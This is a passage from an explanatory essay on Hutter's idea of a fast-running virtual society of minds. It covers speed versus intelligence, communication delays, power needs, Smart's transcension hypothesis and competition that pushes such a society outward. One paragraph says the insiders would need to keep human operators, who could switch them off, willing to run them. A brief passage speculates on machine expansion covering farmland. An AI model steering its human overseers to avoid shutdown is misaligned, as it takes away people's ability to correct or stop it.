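In both cases, someone has to make the hardware. Hutter assumes that robots in factories would build it from the insiders' designs, and that people would soon be too slow to help.

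### The view from outside

Outsiders would lose track of events mainly because the insiders lived so much faster. They could record what happened and replay it slowly. But if the insiders lived a million times faster than people do, one day's recording would hold about 2,700 years of their history. Hutter expects recording equipment would eventually fail to keep up too, leaving outsiders with only broad statistics and physical measurements. The insiders could slow down to talk, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. Someone who attached computers to their brain could follow for longer, until the computers did nearly all the thinking and the person had effectively become an insider.

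Hutter also uses information theory to argue that outsiders who intercepted the society's messages might be unable to tell its literature from random noise. Insiders would want to compress their data to save memory. A compression program replaces patterns with something shorter, so a million zeros in a row become the instruction "write a million zeros". If the compressed file still contained a pattern, a better program could shorten it again. A file that no program can shorten has no patterns left, so it looks random to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it.

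That is true of perfectly compressed data, but a working society would probably leave some patterns in its data. One wrong bit can ruin a compressed file, so engineers add extra information that lets a computer find and fix errors, and an observer might detect this extra information. Outsiders could also learn a lot by watching which factories the robots were building.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that outsiders would abruptly stop understanding the virtual society. In *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares them to foragers near farming communities and farmers near industrial cities. Those outsiders found faster change harder to follow, but never suddenly impossible. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because all those people had the same kind of brain. A farmer could catch up by moving to the city and learning its ways, but nobody could catch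 up that way with a mind running a million times faster.

### The view from inside

If new computers ran the whole simulation twice as fast, the insiders would notice no change within it, because their minds and surroundings would speed up together. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow to half speed. Hutter points out that if computing power grew to infinity by a definite date, the insiders could live through an endless future before that date, while the outside world seemed to slow to a halt.

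Physical limits would stop this speeding-up quite early by the insiders' own clocks. In Solomonoff's timetable, speed doubles every two years of the insiders' time. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer is about 113 doublings faster than a 2026 chip, so they would reach the limit after about 226 of their years. After that they would live at a constant speed, and the outside world would seem almost stopped to them.

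In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers thinks insiders would probably notice a speed explosion, because some processes would stay at their old pace and give them a point of comparison. Better algorithms would also change the way insiders think, in addition to their speed.

The effect of extra speed depends on what speeds up:

| What speeds up | What the minds gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
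| Minds and surroundings together | nothing they could notice | nothing |
| Minds only | more thinking before each decision | fresh information per hour of thought |
| Surroundings only | more information for each decision | time to think it over |

The society could also use its new computing power to run more minds instead of faster ones. This would not make any individual cleverer, but it might make the group cleverer, as an ant colony seems cleverer than a single ant. However, Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and the quality of the result.

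For these reasons Hutter separates speed from intelligence. If two programs always choose the same chess moves, but one takes a second and the other takes an hour, the faster one isn't obviously more intelligent. Chalmers replies that a large enough difference in speed would amount to much the same thing as a difference in intelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and says it would be many levels beyond us.

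His example is convincing for the Manhattan Project's calculations. A team that thought a million times faster could do five years of thinking in under three minutes. But the project spent most of its money on the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and faster physicists would not have made those plants run faster.

### Is there a highest intelligence?

In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake never loses. Nobody can play better, however fast they think, so a world that contained only this game could have a speed explosion but no intelligence explosion. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end. No computer can do that in practice, so chess programs can keep improving, but only towards a fixed limit.

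Hutter thinks something similar may be true of intelligence in general. He and the AI researcher Shane Legg had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave it a score:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce. V is how well the agent can expect to do in each environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. A theoretical agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score, but it would need infinite computing power, so real machines could only approach it.

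A change of scale can make progress towards a fixed limit look explosive, as when an AI is rated by the time between its mistakes. Hutter's example is a chess program whose skill, I, is measured as a share of perfection. On the scale 1/(1 − I), a perfect player's score is infinite. He finds the original scale more sensible, because the last steps towards perfection improve play only slightly. But he notes that tiny differences can decide who wins, as in a sprint.

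The formula is weak evidence that real ability has an upper limit. Hutter and Legg defined the score so that it can't exceed 1, and two agents with nearly equal scores might still differ greatly on hard problems that count for little in the sum.

How far people are below the maximum matters more. If they were close to it, outsiders could replay the virtual society in slow motion and understand it. Like Chalmers, Hutter doubts people are that close, but he can't rule it out. Chess supports this doubt, because programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s and have kept getting better.

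### Life at a million times human speed

*Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains where the figure of a million comes from. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while electronic circuits can switch billions of times. If a brain and an electronic mind both need about a thousand steps for one second's worth of thought, the electronic mind could think roughly a million times faster. One second outside would then last about 11.6 days for that mind.

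A light signal to the far side of the Earth and back travels about 40,000 kilometres:

40,000 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.133 seconds

0.133 × 1,000,000 = 133,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 days

| Event | Time outside | Time for the insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Light crosses 300 metres and returns | two millionths of a second | 2 seconds |
| Light goes to the far side of the Earth and back | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
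| Light goes to the Moon and back | 2.6 seconds | 30 days |
| A person answers a question | 10 seconds | nearly 4 months |
| Light goes to Mars at its closest and back | 6 minutes | 11.5 years |
| A company builds a chip factory | 2 years | 2 million years |

These delays would not make insiders worse than slower minds at controlling things outside. A dam gate that takes a minute to close does so whoever gives the order, and the insiders would have almost two years of their own time to plan the next step. But they would receive little new information from outside in that time. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, warns that very fast decisions may be no better, because they rest on little data.

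Faster sensors would help only up to a point. Suppose a camera pixel catches a million photons a second. Photons arrive at random, so a count of N typically varies by about the square root of N. If the insiders read the pixel once a second, the error is about 0.1%. If they read it every hundred-thousandth of a second, they get about ten photons each time, and the error is about 30%.

A bigger problem for anyone who depended on the insiders is that the insiders' aims might change. If they promised to keep a city's water running for one year, they would have to keep that promise through a million years of their own politics. They could leave such jobs to slow, simple programs, or run some minds at human speed. Sandberg expects fast systems to prefer dealing with each other, since the slowest participant sets the pace of any conversation. High-frequency traders already keep people out of individual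 trades for a similar reason.

Speed also limits the size of a single mind. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) says that a human brain takes about a tenth of a second to respond because of its size and the speed of its nerve signals. A mind a million times faster would have to respond in a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so parts that needed to exchange a signal and a reply could be at most 15 metres apart. For a mind a billion times faster than ours, the limit would be 1.5 centimetres. A planet-sized computer could therefore hold a vast number of fast minds, but it could not be a single fast mind.

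Those minds could still belong to one society. Sandberg notes that an empire loses a province if rebels can establish themselves before its troops arrive, so large empires gave power to local governors. With a delay of a day and a half, insiders on opposite sides of the Earth could communicate faster than Rome could with its provinces. A colony on Mars would wait more than a decade for every reply, so in practice it would have to govern itself.

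### Power, repairs and new physics

In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, the electronics engineer Keith Henson worked out what a community of minds running a million times faster than human ones might need. He assumed that they could comfortably converse with a delay of up to two seconds of their own time, which limits the community to a sphere 300 metres across. Its surface would hold up to 28 million minds in computers the size of a coffee cup. Each computer would use 20 kilowatts, and together they would use about 540 gigawatts, ten times the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. Henson put the sphere deep in the ocean, where a litre of seawater a second would cool each computer. All of them would need about 28,000 tonnes of water a second, roughly the flow of the Yangtze.

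Henson also assumed that the hardware would be a thousand times more energy-efficient than a brain, but present chips are far less efficient. If the brain's computing power matches Kurzweil's estimate and the hardware is as efficient as NVIDIA's Rubin chips, one mind would use about 1.4 kilowatts at human speed and 1.4 gigawatts at a million times that speed. Forty of these faster minds would use as much electricity as all data centres combined did in 2025, and so many chips might not be able to work together quickly enough.

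Somebody also has to run the power station, clear the pumps and replace failed chips. If people do this work, they can switch the society off, so the insiders have to keep them willing to run it. If the insiders use robots instead, the society acts on the outside world every day and needs to know what is happening there. Either way, the society can't be fully separate from the outside world. Chalmers similarly expects even an inward explosion to have effects outside.

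The insiders would also depend on the outside world for better hardware because, as Kelly argued, new knowledge of matter has to wait for experiments. Simulations could rarely replace these experiments, Takahashi explains, because a simulation has to follow matter in finer detail to find its unknown properties, which usually makes it slower than reality. Even if robots could design, test and build a new generation of computers in eight hours, the wait would feel like about 900 years to the insiders.

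Hutter lists the discovery of new physics among the things that might be harder or impossible in a virtual world. Insiders who could read the program that runs their world would know all of its laws, but the program would contain only the physics its programmers had put in. The insiders would need a laboratory outside the virtual world to learn more about real matter.

### Smart's inner space

The futurist John Smart believes that every advanced civilisation ends up somewhere like Hutter's virtual world. In *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2011), he proposes that they move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers, and finally into something like a black hole. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations even though many Earth-like planets are probably much older than ours, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

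Smart's main evidence is that the most complex things in the universe have occupied smaller and smaller places. He traces them from galaxies to stars, to life on and around planets, to human cities, and expects intelligent computers to come next. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) found a related trend when he plotted how much energy flows each second through a gram of various systems, which has risen over cosmic history. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, while a human brain uses about 14.

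Neither trend is strong evidence about the future. Stars lie inside galaxies and cities lie on planets, so each item on Smart's list had to be smaller than the one before. High energy flow is also a poor sign of complexity, since a kettle uses about 70 times as much power per kilogram as a brain. Life has spread as well as shrunk. Smart accepts that life colonised the land and that robots will soon colonise the solar system, but he thinks such expansions are brief and limited.

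Smart admits that today's science may be unable to prove his hypothesis, but he suggests ways to test it. If it is correct, radio signals from each young civilisation should stop when it reaches its singularity, and planets with signs of life should be rarer in the older, inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone. A shortage of such planets there would be stronger evidence than an absence of signals, which would also fit a galaxy with no one else in it. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), Smart still held that "our destiny is density".

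The hypothesis can explain the Fermi paradox only if almost every civilisation follows the path it describes. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that a civilisation could do most of its computing at home and still send cheap probes to nearby stars. Smart had already argued that civilisations that stay in ordinary space would be rare failures of development, and that advanced ones might think it wrong to send probes because these would make other civilisations too much like their own. But a single exception could fill the galaxy if it had billions of years to spread.

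The LessWrong post gives a different reason for turning inward. A signal to the nearest star and back takes 8.5 years, which would feel like 8.5 million years to a mind running a million times faster than a human's, so exploration might never seem worth the wait. Several readers objected that a machine could wait anyway, or send probes that think slowly.

### Would competition push the society outward?

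Hutter expects insiders to compete for computing power. Those who want more and get it can run more copies of themselves, so their share of the society grows. Suppose one insider in a million starts a group that doubles its computing power every year by building computers outside, while the others keep what they have. After 20 years, that group would own half of the total. Sandberg (1999) similarly concluded in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that competition for any resource inside a civilisation creates a strong incentive to expand.

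Inward growth might take fewer resources at first, and during that time people outside would have little to fear. But this growth ends when the computers can't get any better, and present chip technology has only about eight doublings of energy efficiency left. After that, more computing takes more energy. Even Clément Vidal, who works with Smart, has studied how a civilisation might travel from star to star in search of energy, as Centauri Dreams describes.

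A society could avoid this if it consisted of one mind or had a government strong enough to stop anyone from expanding. Hutter thinks such a government might have to abolish privacy and severely limit freedom. Long communication delays would make its job harder, since rebels on Mars would have had years to prepare by the time it heard of their rebellion.

Hanson doubts that expansion would quickly push people aside. Farmers soon drove foragers off good farmland, but industry has left most farmland alone through many doublings of its output, because factories take up little space. A machine economy might do the same if it needed little land. Its computers might fit in a small area, but solar power takes a lot of land. By Binder's figures, panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings above present energy use. If the machines relied on solar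 power from the ground and doubled their energy use every year from today's total, their panels would cover all land, including farmland, in about eight years.
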